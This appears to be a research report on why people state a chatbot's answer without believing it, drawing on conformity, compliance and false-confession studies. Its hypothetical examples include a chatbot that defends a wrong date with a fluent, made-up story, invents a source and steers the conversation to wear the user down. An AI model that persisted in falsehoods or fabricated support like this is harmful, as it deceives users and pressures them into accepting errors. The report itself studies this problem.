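# Giving In to AI Disagreement Without Being Convinced

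## What it means to give in without being convinced

People who disagree with a chatbot, or with another automated source of advice, sometimes give the machine's answer instead of their own. Some have changed their minds, while others still think they were right but go along because holding out would take too much time or trouble. Social psychologists began studying this difference in the 1950s, in experiments on groups of people, and their work supplies many of the concepts and methods for studying it with AI.

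Suppose a user correctly mentions to a chatbot that a local bridge opened in 1932. The chatbot replies that it opened in 1934, and when the user objects, it repeats that date with a fluent account of construction delays. After the third round, the user types "fine, you're right".

That reply fits at least four states of mind. The user may have found the account of the delays a good reason to think 1934 more likely, which is persuasion by argument. Or they may have ignored the account and reasoned that a system trained on so much text probably has the date right. This is deference, a belief based on trust in the source rather than on its arguments. Persuasion and deference are both forms of conviction, which means coming to think that the AI's answer is more likely right than one's own. A user in a hurry may have adopted the new date without comparing it with what they remembered, which is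 unreflective acceptance. Finally, the user may still think 1932 more likely and have typed the reply to end the argument. This is giving in, which means stating or acting on the AI's answer while still thinking that one's own is more likely right.

The transcript looks the same in all four cases, but users may act differently afterward. A user who gave in will probably still write 1932 in an article about the bridge, while a persuaded user will write 1934. Some users fall between giving in and being convinced, such as someone who now thinks the two dates are equally likely.

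### Compliance and its neighbours

Psychologists usually call giving in "compliance". *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958) set this term beside identification and internalization. Looking back on that work, *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) explained that people comply when they accept influence to get a favourable reaction from someone else, whether a reward, an escape from punishment or approval. Identification means accepting influence to keep up a satisfying relationship with the other party, or to be like them. Internalization means accepting influence because the new belief or behaviour fits one's own values, and it is most likely when the source is credible.

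Kelman at first distinguished only between public conformity and private acceptance. In his doctoral research, published in 1953, seventh-grade pupils heard a message about comic books that contradicted their views, then wrote essays giving their own opinions. Some had strong instructions and a guaranteed reward for supporting the message, while others had more freedom. The pupils under pressure conformed more in their essays, but separate questionnaires given before and after showed that the freer pupils changed their attitudes more. Kelman later dropped this distinction because cases such as religious conversion fitted neither category. Converts' beliefs did change, but they still depended on outside support.

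The three-way version predicts that compliance should show only while the influencing party can observe the person, identification only while the relationship is on the person's mind, and internalization whenever the issue comes up. Kelman tested this in the 1958 experiment by playing Black college freshmen one of four recorded interviews about the US Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. Depending on the recording, the speaker came across as controlling rewards and penalties, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then filled in one questionnaire under the speaker's surveillance, one that only kept the speaker in mind, and one with neither surveillance nor a reminder. Their attitudes changed in the predicted pattern. The changes that the controlling speaker produced appeared under surveillance, while those that the credible speaker produced appeared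 even without surveillance or a reminder.

These categories only partly match the four states. Internalization is linked to credibility, so it covers much of deference as well as persuasion by argument. Compliance is defined by a motive, whereas giving in is defined by a mismatch between what people say and what they believe. It is also unclear whether anyone complies with a machine at all. *Trust Me on This One* (Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers, 2021), a study of conversational assistants, considered compliance more relevant to other people and social groups. That is plausible for compliance aimed at winning approval, since few users need a chatbot to like them. It is less plausible for compliance aimed at avoiding unpleasantness, because a user can escape a tedious argument by agreeing. The cost of disagreeing is the time, effort, unpleasantness or penalty that people bear for keeping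 their own answer, and it does not depend on whether the other party has feelings.

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) makes a related distinction between two reasons for going along with others. Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations, which in practice often means avoiding disapproval or conflict. Informational influence occurs when people accept what others tell them as evidence about reality. The two usually occur together. To illustrate nearly pure informational influence, Deutsch and Gerard imagined someone who judges which of two lines is longer and then learns that a trusted measuring instrument gives a different answer. A chatbot falls somewhere between that instrument and a human group, because it supplies answers as an instrument does but can also argue back.

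### What Asch's students said about the lines

Deutsch and Gerard were reworking an experiment that Asch (1956) described in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*. Asch seated one student with seven to nine accomplices and asked everyone in turn to say aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. The student answered next to last. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the accomplices all chose the same wrong line, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. Among the 123 male college students tested this way, 36.8 per cent of answers on those 12 rounds were errors in the majority's direction. Among 37 students who wrote down their answers alone, the error rate was 0.7 per cent.

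Individuals varied widely around the average. Twenty-nine of the 123 never went along, about a quarter went along on eight or more rounds, and six did so every time. Macmillan's textbook section *14.2 Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions* reports that in later repetitions, conformity declined somewhat in North America but remained considerable.

Asch interviewed the students right after the session, and no single explanation fits their answers. He asked 54 of them whether the others had made them doubt their accuracy, and 70 per cent said yes. He asked 47 about their eyesight, and 40 per cent had doubted it. Doubt tended to be more common among students who yielded more, but many who held firm had felt it too.

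Asch sorted yielding into three levels. A very few students insisted that the wrong lines had looked right to them, though he suspected that their judgment, rather than their vision, had slipped without their noticing. Others still saw the lines correctly but concluded that the group must know better, which this report calls deferring. One of them, who yielded eight times, was "Visually sure I was right, judged that I certainly was wrong." The remaining students yielded only in what they said, which this report calls giving in. They saw the lines clearly and did not think the group's judgment was better, but went along so as not to stand out. One admitted to giving answers he knew were wrong and said his main concern was merging into the group.

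Asch didn't report how many students were at each level, and many had mixed reasons. One who yielded on all 12 rounds thought the others were probably wrong but was never absolutely sure, and said that "it was easiest to string along". The 36.8 per cent figure therefore covers all changed answers, whether or not the student was convinced. Schreuter and colleagues wrote that Asch's participants went along even though they knew the answer was incorrect, but that was true of only some of the people he interviewed.

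Conversely, a few students became convinced that the group was right and they were wrong, but still reported the line they saw because they thought honesty required it. So keeping the same answer doesn't prove that a student's belief stayed the same either.

Deutsch and Gerard tested how much of the effect depended on facing the group. They ran the task with 101 New York University students, using three accomplices and 24 rounds with wrong answers. Among students who had not written down their own answers beforehand, those who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the group's direction. Those who sat behind partitions, pressing buttons and seeing lights that supposedly showed the others' choices, made 5.92. These figures suggest that most of the influence remained without face-to-face contact, and the researchers attributed much of what remained to informational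 influence. But some students did not realize that their answers were anonymous, so the gap probably understates the social pressure.

### Tests that separate giving in from conviction

Researchers cannot tell from interviews alone whether someone who gave in was convinced. Asch conducted most of each interview before revealing the deception, and found the answers guarded. He asked 58 students how often they had answered against their own first choice. Nearly all of those who had yielded gave too low a number, and the average shortfall across the whole group was four rounds. Researchers have several better methods, though each misses something.

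**A private measure** is a question about belief whose answer the AI or the group will not see, so the person gains nothing by agreeing. If the bridge user writes 1932 on a form that the chatbot never receives, the user probably gave in. Privacy is hard to arrange. In one variation, Asch let 14 students write their answers while the others spoke aloud, and the error rate fell to 12.5 per cent. But all but one of the 14 assumed that he would compare their sheets with the group's answers, so the remaining errors could reflect either conviction or leftover pressure. People may also repeat in private what they said in public to stay consistent. A private measure also does not distinguish persuasion from deference or unreflective acceptance, since all three can lead to the same private answer.

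**A delayed measure** repeats the question after the exchange is over. On Kelman's account, mere compliance should have disappeared by then. Asch asked students who had yielded at least six times to judge several of the same lines again some 15 to 20 minutes later, and they all judged correctly. But he had just told them about the accomplices, which removed both the pressure and any reason to trust the group. A student who had sincerely deferred would also have judged correctly, so the result doesn't show that the students had only hidden their view. With longer delays, people can look the fact up or forget the argument that convinced them, so someone who was convinced can look like someone who only gave in.

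Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to report the answer they think most likely, but a group prize can make them conform more. Deutsch and Gerard offered theatre tickets to every member of the five groups that made the fewest errors, and errors in the group's direction rose from 5.92 to 12.47, even though the students still sat behind partitions. The prize rewarded accuracy but also made each group a team, and seven of the 15 students in this condition spontaneously mentioned an obligation to the others. Paying each person individually for a private answer avoids this problem. If the payment depends on what the person says in the chat, however, giving in can cost them money, which reduces the behaviour the researcher wants to count. Telling people that their answers will be checked may have little effect. When Asch told 11 students that he would measure the lines at the end and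 show them their mistakes, they erred on 36.7 per cent of the critical rounds, almost exactly the original rate.

Confidence ratings show changes that a simple choice hides. A user who goes from 95 to 55 per cent sure of 1932 has lost much of their confidence without changing their answer. In *Impact of Contextual and Personal Determinants on Online Social Conformity*, Wijenayake, van Berkel and colleagues had 50 people answer quiz questions and rate their confidence. They then showed them an invented chart of other people's answers and let them revise both their answer and their rating. At least once, 78 per cent switched to the majority's answer, and people conformed more when they had been unsure to begin with. This suggests informational influence, though unsure people may also see less point in holding out.

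Asking people for a first answer can change how much they yield. Deutsch and Gerard found that students behind partitions made an average of 5.92 errors when they wrote nothing before seeing the others' choices. The average fell to 3.90 when they first wrote their own judgment on an erasable pad, and to 1.37 when they wrote it on paper. An experiment that records first answers may therefore find less yielding than ordinary conversation would.

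**Randomly varying the burden of disagreeing** comes closest to testing the cause directly. The researcher shows everyone the same claim and arguments, then randomly assigns them to conditions where keeping their own answer is easy or burdensome. For instance, some might close the discussion with one click, while others must reply in writing to each objection. If more people state the AI's answer when disagreeing is burdensome, the burden caused the difference, but it may have done so in more than one way. Tired people can accept the answer without thinking, which is not giving in. A chatbot that argues for longer also supplies more arguments, and users may take its persistence as a sign that it has good grounds. Adding a private measure to both conditions helps with these problems, but the comparison still gives only an average effect and does not identify who gave in.

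### A worked example

A private measure and a control group are enough to estimate roughly how many people give in without being convinced. In a hypothetical example, 100 people first answer a factual question correctly, then talk to a chatbot that argues for a particular wrong answer. By the end of the chat, 40 of them state the chatbot's answer, and 30 still give it when asked privately afterwards. In a comparable control group of 100 people who answer the question twice without talking to the chatbot, five switch to that same wrong answer.

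The ten people who stated the chatbot's answer but did not repeat it in private appear to have given in. Of the 30 who repeated it, about five would probably have drifted to it anyway, which leaves about 25 whom the chatbot convinced. When someone's first answer is correct and their final answer, after AI advice, is incorrect, researchers call the change a harmful switch. A study that kept only the chat answers would report 40 harmful switches, but it would report the same number if the chatbot had convinced nobody, 35 people had given in and the other five had drifted.

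The subtraction depends on several assumptions:

- The private answers are honest. If four of the 30 suspected that someone would compare their answers and stayed consistent for that reason, the split becomes 21 convinced and 14 who gave in.
- Nobody held out in the chat and then accepted the chatbot's answer in private. Asch's doubting but independent students show that this can happen. If three people did so here, only 27 of the original 40 kept the chatbot's answer, and 13 gave in.
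- Chance works alike in both groups, and people who drift to the wrong answer stay there. If some drift back between the two questions, part of the ten is noise.
- Nothing else changed between the chat and the private question, such as a second look at the problem or a fading memory of the argument.

With a sample this small, a count of ten in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 17 per cent. The figure of 25 also combines persuasion, deference and unreflective acceptance. Adding a group that saw the chatbot's answer without any arguments would give some idea of how much the arguments contributed.

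A harmful switch does not show that someone reasoned badly, either. If a person gets 70 per cent of two-option questions right and an advisor gets 90 per cent right, with independent errors, they will disagree on about 34 of 100 questions, and the advisor will be right on 27 of those. A person who always deferred would make 27 helpful switches and seven harmful ones, raising their score from 70 to 90. An experiment that includes only questions the person starts out getting right will record the harmful switches but none of the helpful ones.

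Deutsch and Gerard made a similar point about human groups. People learn early that the judgments of others are often reliable evidence, and it would be odd to give those judgments no weight. Changing an answer is therefore not in itself a loss of autonomy. A person who defers because the advisor has a better record is using their own judgment about whom to trust, and can withdraw that trust if the record gets worse. Accuracy cannot justify giving in, though, because the person states the answer they think is less likely to be right. Giving in can still be a sensible way to drop a trivial dispute. One of Asch's students, who yielded ten times when judging lines, said he would "figure it wasn't important enough to stand out".

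## Why the cost of arguing could make people yield

The student in Asch's study who went along because the matter seemed trivial was weighing the value of a right answer against the trouble of giving it. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the same trade-off could work in a dispute with a chatbot.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a person thinks theirs is right with probability p. A correct final answer is worth V to them and a wrong one is worth nothing. Keeping their answer is worth pV on average and switching is worth (1 − p)V, so they gain (2p − 1)V by keeping it. Let C be the extra cost of ending the dispute still in disagreement rather than by agreeing.

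If p has fallen below one half, the person is now convinced that the AI's answer is more likely to be right, and will switch even if C is zero. If p is still above one half but (2p − 1)V is smaller than C, the person gives in, because they are better off stating an answer they think is probably wrong.

Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of their answer (p = 0.9) and disagreeing costs them C = 1. If a correct answer is worth V = 10, keeping theirs earns them 8 more on average than giving in, before the cost of disagreeing, so they hold out. If a correct answer is worth only 1, keeping theirs earns 0.8 more, which is less than the cost, so they yield even though they are just as confident. More generally, people in the model give in when p is between one half and (1 + C/V)/2. With V = 10 and C = 1, the upper limit is 0.55, so only people who are close to undecided give in. When C is as large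 as V, even someone who is almost certain gives in.

Arguments and costs can also combine to make a person yield. Suppose V = 10 and C = 3. A person who is 90 per cent sure of their answer gains 8 by holding out, which is more than the cost of 3, so they hold out. If the chatbot's arguments lower their confidence to 60 per cent, they gain only 2, so they yield while still thinking their own answer is more likely to be right. Neither the arguments nor the cost would have been enough alone, so researchers can't always attribute a switch to just one of them.

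The model's main consequence is that people who can simply close the window should rarely give in. They can keep their view without another word, so C is near zero. However, V depends on what the person does with the answer. The user who typed "fine, you're right" about the bridge loses nothing by it if they still write 1932 in their article. The value of being right in the chat is then also near zero, so even slight awkwardness could be enough to make them agree. The model therefore allows for many transcripts in which people concede without meaning it, but few cases where they act on an answer they disbelieve. Those cases should occur mainly where people cannot easily leave, such as when a customer needs a support bot to approve a refund.

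### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) used similar reasoning to explain overreliance, which it defines as accepting an AI's wrong suggestions. It argued that accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, and that people weigh this against the effort of solving the problem themselves or checking the answer. If so, people should accept fewer wrong answers when checking is easier or when a correct answer pays more.

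They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the route that supposedly led there. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake.

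The researchers first varied the effort required. Participants who saw only the AI's suggestions followed wrong ones more often in 25-by-25 mazes than in 10-by-10 mazes. Highlighting the route made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance in 50-by-50 mazes, which were the hardest to solve unaided. When the researchers described the route in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it, participants accepted more wrong suggestions in both the 25-by-25 and 50-by-50 mazes.

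Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance in a study of 114 people. In another study, 76 people repeatedly chose between 100 credits for solving a maze with only a suggestion and fewer credits for solving one with an explanation. On average, they gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

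These results support the general idea that people respond to effort and reward when they use AI advice. But the researchers varied how hard it was to check a suggestion, not how hard it was to disagree with it. Someone who doesn't check may never form an answer of their own, so following the suggestion is deference or unreflective acceptance. Someone who checks and finds a mistake can reject the suggestion as easily as accept it, since either way they pick an exit, so C in the model was about zero throughout.

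In the most obvious version of the explanation, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and average overreliance fell to 0 per cent. Only 15 people saw this version, but the result is what the model predicts when a mistake is plain and rejecting it has no downside. Asch's students often went along with mistakes that were just as plain, but rejecting those mistakes meant contradicting a room full of people.

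### What could make a chatbot costly to contradict

A chatbot has no disapproving face, so whatever discourages people from contradicting it must come from the conversation itself or from what depends on that conversation. One possible deterrent is conversational dominance, in which one party controls a conversation through the length of their turns, by choosing the topic or by directing the exchange. In *Describing Conversational Dominance*, Itakura (2001) divided it into three aspects. Quantitative dominance is about how much each person says, participatory dominance is about who gets to speak, for instance by interrupting, and sequential dominance is a speaker's tendency to control what the other person does next. Itakura considered sequential dominance the most significant because it is most closely tied to control of the topic.

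Itakura and Tsui (2004), in *Gender and conversational dominance in Japanese conversation*, counted a speaker as dominant if a significantly higher share of their attempts to control the conversation succeeded than of their partner's. They recorded eight pairs of Japanese students, each a man and a woman, for about ten minutes and analysed roughly the last 100 turns. A question or statement succeeded only if the other person gave the kind of response it called for. In one conversation, a man remarked that a pupil he tutored did not understand the English word "we", and his remark succeeded because the woman echoed it. She then suggested that the pupil might know only "My name is", but her attempt failed because he challenged it, answering that the pupil didn't know even that.

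By this measure, one of the women dominated and none of the men did. Measured by interruptions and overlaps, a man dominated in two pairs and a woman in one. The researchers also read three of the conversations closely and found that the men told stories and claimed expertise while the women supported them in doing so. They concluded that speakers build dominance together.

In a typed chat the parties take turns, so they can hardly interrupt each other, but the length of their messages and who steers the topic still matter. Suppose the chatbot in the bridge example ends each reply with a new question about the construction delays. A user who answers is now discussing the delays instead of why they remember 1932. If the user ignores the question, the attempt at control fails. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes such an exchange with a chatbot named Day, which brought up topics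 and drew inferences about the user's personality. One participant accepted Day's framing but still asserted their own plans for the evening. This kind of dominance raises C only if users find it awkward to change the subject or end the chat, and counting moves does not show whether they do.

Long replies could make arguing harder because they take effort to answer. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), the median first reply ranged from 87 words for Gemini to 191 for Claude, which most adults can read in under a minute. Checking the claims takes longer. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, the standard conversations contained about 26 separate claims each. At one minute per claim, a user would need almost half an hour to check them all. But users can disagree with a claim without checking it, so length matters mainly to people who feel they owe the chatbot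 a rebuttal. So far there is little sign that length alone wears people down, since roughly halving the replies in *Just the Facts* did not detectably weaken their effect.

A chatbot also never tires. When two people argue, each further round takes time and effort from both, and either can hope that the other will drop the matter. A user arguing with a chatbot can't hope for that. In the model, only the time and effort still to come count, because an hour already spent is gone whether the user agrees or not. A user who expects ten more rounds therefore has more reason to yield than one who expects the next reply to be the last. Still, most chatbots reply only when the user writes, so this should matter little unless the user still needs something from the conversation, such as a finished document.

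People may carry over politeness from human advisors to AI. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a judgment task and then offered them advice. Even the experienced people took some advice from novices, and the researchers inferred that people are reluctant to reject help completely. But they may not have been giving in, because a novice's view can improve an expert's judgment if their errors partly cancel out. People may also overestimate what politeness requires. Ache, Rader and Hütter found in 2020 that advisors want others to use their advice, but not too much, as they note in *Sometimes we should ignore advice*. It is an open question whether users feel any such obligation to a chatbot.

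Harvey and Fischer's *Taking advice* reports that experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments as on others, apparently to share responsibility when an error would be serious. The model, however, implies that people should give in less when a correct answer is worth more. If following advice protects people from blame, C includes the blame they would bear for rejecting it and being wrong. That part of C grows with the stakes, so raising the stakes may not reduce giving in.

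### What false confessions suggest

Research on false confessions offers the closest human parallel, because it studies people who say something they know is untrue to end a conversation. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research and uses a 1985 classification that drew on the distinction between normative and informational influence. Apart from confessions made without any pressure, the classification divides false confessions into compliant and internalized ones.

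In a compliant false confession, suspects know they are innocent but confess to end the ordeal, avoid a heavier penalty or get something the police have offered or hinted at. Some have confessed so they could sleep, make a phone call or go home. Such suspects often come to believe that the short-term benefits outweigh the long-term harm. This corresponds to giving in without being convinced. In an internalized false confession, which corresponds to being convinced, suspects come to believe they may really have committed the crime. In 1973, 18-year-old Peter Reilly found his mother beaten to death. After hours of interrogation, and after hearing that he had failed a supposedly infallible lie-detector test, he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." He later described a vivid false memory of killing her. The written confession alone may not show whether a suspect was convinced or only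 gave in.

Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, produced both kinds in the laboratory. Students did a reaction-time task on a computer, at a fast or a slow pace, and were told not to press one key. The researchers then accused them of damaging the computer by pressing that key. All the students were innocent and at first denied the charge. In some cases, an accomplice claimed to have seen the student hit the key. As Kassin and colleagues report, 48 per cent of students signed a confession without this false testimony and 94 per cent signed with it. A substantial number of those who signed also came to believe that they were guilty. Both this belief and invented memories were more common among students who had worked fast and heard the witness than among those who had worked slowly and heard no witness.

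The rise from 48 to 94 per cent doesn't measure giving in. False testimony gave the students a reason to doubt their memory, which in the model lowers p, and it may also have made further denial seem pointless. A chatbot that invents a source for the 1934 date could affect the bridge user in the same two ways. Doctored evidence can be even more convincing. In a later experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, participants saw edited video of themselves apparently stealing money in a gambling game. All of them confessed, and most believed it.

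A study without false evidence comes closer to testing whether the effort of disagreeing makes people yield. Madon and colleagues (2012), in *Temporal discounting*, asked students whether they had done various criminal or unethical things. The first experiment had 81 psychology students, according to Iowa State University's *Iowa State study examines why innocent suspects may confess to a crime*. One consequence of their answers was a long set of repetitive questions right away. The other was a meeting with a police officer several weeks later to discuss the answers in detail. The students shifted their admissions to avoid the repetitive questions. The study doesn't show that these admissions were false, since some students may really have done what they admitted. But it does show that tedium alone can change what people say about themselves, even when they expect a worse consequence later.

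The model can represent this by discounting V when the benefit of being right comes later. The person who is 90 per cent sure, with V = 10 and C = 1, gains 8 by holding out. If that gain is weeks away and they give it only a tenth of its weight, it counts as 0.8, which is less than C, so they yield. *Just as I Expected* reports that people in a study of this kind became more willing to discount the later consequence as the interview went on. It also notes that interrogators commonly try to make suspects believe that questioning will continue, perhaps indefinitely, until they confess. According to *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations*, people also become more short-sighted when they are tired or when the later consequences are uncertain. Someone who argues with a chatbot late at night about a fact they may never need would meet both conditions.

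The parallel fails in several places, however, most importantly because suspects in custody cannot leave. Most interrogations of ordinary suspects in the United States and Britain last between half an hour and two hours. Of 125 proven false confessions, 47 had a recorded interrogation length, which averaged 16.3 hours, including breaks. Suspects may also be isolated and short of sleep. In a version of the computer-crash experiment, people who had stayed awake all night were more likely to sign a false confession the next morning. Interrogators also represent an authority that can punish, and they can imply leniency in return for a confession. An ordinary chatbot has none of these powers, and its user can end the exchange by closing the window. False-confession research therefore shows that people will say what they disbelieve to escape a bad enough situation, but it can't show that an ordinary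 chat is bad enough. The research is more relevant where a system controls something the user needs.

### Resistance, leaving and how to test the cost account

A persistent chatbot could also have the opposite effect by provoking reactance, the resistance people feel when pushed. They would then hold to 1932 more firmly with every round. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that people were harder to persuade when they saw a chatbot as politically biased. The study also compared how much users argued back in different conversations. But people who suspect bias may just trust the chatbot less, so a drop in persuasion doesn't prove reactance.

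Users may also leave without accepting the chatbot's answer or saying that they do, and a study that analyses only completed conversations will miss them. Experiments often remove this option. *Deflecting the Value Compass*, for example, required participants to send at least five messages. Such a requirement could make giving in look more common than it is in daily life, especially if agreeing lets participants finish sooner for the same pay. Disagreeing takes almost no effort in other experiments. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss each question for up to five minutes and then submit an updated answer, so they could disagree without having to win the argument or end it.

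Saying that people yielded because of the cost of arguing is circular if researchers infer that cost from the fact that people yielded. Researchers need to vary the cost themselves and also measure what people privately believe. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the chatbot argues for a wrong answer.

| Change to the dispute | If people give in to avoid the cost | If arguments convince them | If pressure provokes reactance |
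|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing takes more work, with the same arguments | More people state the AI's answer, but private answers barely change | Little change in stated or private answers | Fewer people state the AI's answer |
| A button ends the dispute without agreement | Fewer people state the AI's answer, but private answers barely change | Little change in stated or private answers | Resistance may ease, because people feel less trapped |
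| The chatbot persists but gives no facts | About as many people state the AI's answer | Far fewer people state or privately accept it | People resist at least as much |
| A correct final answer pays more | Fewer people state an answer they disbelieve, unless disagreeing also exposes them to more blame | Little change, unless people check the arguments more carefully | No clear prediction |

The strongest evidence that people yield because arguing is burdensome would be a gap between their stated and private answers that widens as the burden grows and nearly disappears when they can leave freely. If people privately accept the AI's answer as often as they state it, then giving in without being convinced explains little. If the gap stays the same however easy it is to leave, that would count against at least the simple form of this explanation and suggest politeness or habit instead.

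*Just the Facts* tested something close to the third row. The AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs shrank sharply when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, which suggests that people were convinced rather than worn down. But the researchers measured how far people's belief ratings fell, and a person could keep a high rating without having to argue for it. We can therefore learn little from this result about disputes in which users must get the system's agreement before they can move on.

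## Experiments on conformity to robots, bots and groups of AI agents

The students in Asch's conformity experiments risked the disapproval of a room full of people by disagreeing. Several research teams have since replaced those people with robots, bots or AI agents, which can give a wrong answer just as firmly but can't think less of anyone who contradicts them. If people still go along, they may take the machines' agreement as evidence, dislike being outnumbered even by machines, or copy an answer without much thought.

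### Robots judging lines

Brandstetter, Rácz and colleagues (2014), in *A peer pressure experiment*, repeated Asch's line task with four small humanoid NAO robots as the other group members. They also ran a verbal task in which people gave the past tense of verbs. Participants conformed to human peers, especially on ambiguous items, but not significantly to the robots. Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, describe another attempt, in which the robots looked at one another before answering so that they acted in step. This also produced no significant conformity.

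Children may respond differently. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) had 60 adults judge lines alone, with human peers or with NAO robots. The adults followed the humans but resisted the robots. The researchers also tested 43 children aged seven to nine, whose judgments became significantly less accurate when three robots gave wrong answers (Discover, *Children Give in to Robot Peer Pressure*). Vollmer's university, Bielefeld University (2018), announced that children adopt a false claim when a group of robots makes it. But the children answered aloud in front of the robots, so their answers don't show what they believed. Vollmer told Bower of *Science News* that children may yield to a robot's pressure because they see it as a social character. They may also have thought that the robots knew better.

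Two later studies found some conformity among adults. Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues (2023), in *Asch Meets HRI*, report that Elson, Derrick and Merino (2022) showed 119 people aged 19 to 24 a simulated video call in which seven NAO robots judged the lines first. About 52 per cent of the participants did not conform, compared with 26 per cent in Asch's experiment, and conformity dropped significantly in the second half of the session. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022) placed a single NAO robot in a human group, and adults tended to conform. Some of the pressure may have come from the people in the group, although the paper's title attributes normative influence to the robot.

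Both usual explanations for conformity predict that adults will mostly resist robots in the line task. The robots were plainly wrong, so their answers were poor evidence, and disagreeing with them had no unpleasant consequences.

### Questions with no obvious answer

Salomons and colleagues reasoned that robots might have more influence when people could doubt their own answers. They had 30 people play a version of the card game Dixit with three MyKeepon robots, which are 15 centimetres tall and shaped like snowmen. In each of 20 rounds, the player saw a word such as "irony" and chose which of six cards with whimsical drawings fitted it best. Half the players then saw an anonymous count of the votes for each card, and the other half saw only the cards. Everyone could then change their choice. Afterwards, a screen showed the official answer, followed by everyone's final choices by name.

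In six of the rounds, the robots unanimously chose a reasonable card other than the player's. Players who saw the votes switched to the robots' card in 29 per cent of these rounds, compared with 6 per cent for players who didn't see them. The switches were not necessarily harmful, since the robots' card was the official answer in three of the six rounds.

The players' explanations suggest that they switched mostly because the robots convinced them. When the researchers asked whether and why they had changed answers because of the robots, 69 per cent of those who saw the votes mentioned the robots' intelligence or the reliability of a group, and nobody mentioned peer pressure. One wrote, "I assumed I wouldn't be the lone right one." In one round all the players thought the same card fit, and none of them switched. Players who had switched and been right switched again in 55 per cent of the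 next test rounds, compared with 29 per cent for those who had switched and been wrong. This difference suggests that players used the group as evidence, because someone who only wanted to avoid standing out would have had much the same reason to switch after a mistake as before it.

The players' ratings of pressure fit this account less well. On a five-point scale, those who saw the votes reported more pressure from the robots (2.73) than those who did not (1.6), and among the 15 who saw them, people who felt more pressure switched more often. The paper labels 1 "agree" and 5 "disagree", which would reverse these results but is probably a mistake. But a person can feel pressure and also be convinced, because three votes for another card are a reason to reconsider. The study didn't ask players privately which card they still preferred, so it can't show how many gave in without being convinced.

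In *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, Salomons, Sebo and colleagues (2021) tried to separate informational conformity, in which people treat others' choices as evidence, from normative conformity, in which people go along because they dislike standing alone. Their 63 participants played a subjective game with robots, and the researchers varied how much players knew about the robots' answers and whether players knew that they were in the minority. Knowing more about the answers should make players switch more if the conformity is informational, and knowing that they are in the minority should make them switch more if it is normative. The researchers concluded that robots cause both kinds.

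The evidence for normative influence is harder to interpret, because learning that everyone else disagrees is also informative. A player who then changes their answer may have been convinced. A cleaner test would give all players the same information about the robots' choices and vary only whether the robots could see the player's final answer.

### The same advice as text and as speech

Schreuter and colleagues tested a single assistant instead of a group. In an online quiz of 20 general-knowledge questions, 163 participants had 30 seconds to choose each answer, then received a comment from the assistant and could change their choice. The assistant's comments were prepared in advance, and none confirmed the first answer. In some, the assistant steered people toward a particular alternative, and in others it only asked whether they were sure. The researchers randomly assigned participants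 to read the comments, hear them in a synthetic voice or hear them from a voice actor who occasionally said "uhm".

On average, people changed 19.4 per cent of their answers with text, 23.1 per cent with the robotic voice and 30.0 per cent with the human voice. Only the difference between text and the human voice was significant. People may have deferred to the human voice because it made the assistant seem more knowledgeable, or given in to it because ignoring it felt rude. The difference could also have arisen because some people skipped the text, whereas the recordings played automatically.

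The percentages include every changed answer, even those that went from wrong to right or to an answer the assistant had not suggested. The study also had no control group that answered twice without advice. The comparison between voices is therefore more useful than the rates.

### Bots that the researchers labelled as bots

*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) reports much higher conformity. In 2022, 72 students at Heidelberg University answered 23 general-knowledge questions and gave their opinions on six statements about economic policy. They answered everything again after seeing the choices of three bots, which had nicknames and AI-generated faces. The instructions made clear that these were bots. The bots agreed with one another on 20 of the general-knowledge questions and on all the policy statements.

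The index of conformity on facts was 63.4 per cent. To calculate it, the researchers took the share of initial disagreements on which a student switched to the bots' answer and subtracted the share of initial agreements that the student abandoned. A student who adopted the bots' answer on seven of ten disagreements and left it on one of ten agreements would score 70 minus 10, or 60 per cent. The index is therefore not the percentage of questions on which students switched. The paper does not report how often the bots were wrong, so the index could include many switches to correct answers. Students who had got fewer questions right on their own conformed more, as would be expected if they were using the bots to fill gaps in their knowledge. Their pay also depended largely on their accuracy on the second attempt.

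On the policy statements, the bots' answers depended on the student's own. For some students, the bots' answers were two steps away on a five-point scale, toward the opposite view, and for others they were on the student's side but stronger. On average, students moved 22.9 per cent of the distance toward the bots' answers, or about half a step when the bots were two steps away. The researchers had predicted that only normative influence could produce this movement, since opinions have no correct answers, and they concluded that the influence was primarily normative.

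That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. People can treat others' views on economic policy as informative, because those views depend partly on facts about what the policies do. The researchers had told students that the bots decided about as well as average people, but they note that students may still have taken the bots' agreement as a sign of underlying data or expertise. Students who had done worse on the factual questions also changed their opinions more, which suggests that uncertainty played a part.

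The shorter time limit is another possible explanation. Students had 20 seconds per question the first time but only 10 the second time, when they also had three other answers to look at. Some may have accepted the visible answer because they didn't think the statement through again, rather than out of a wish to belong.

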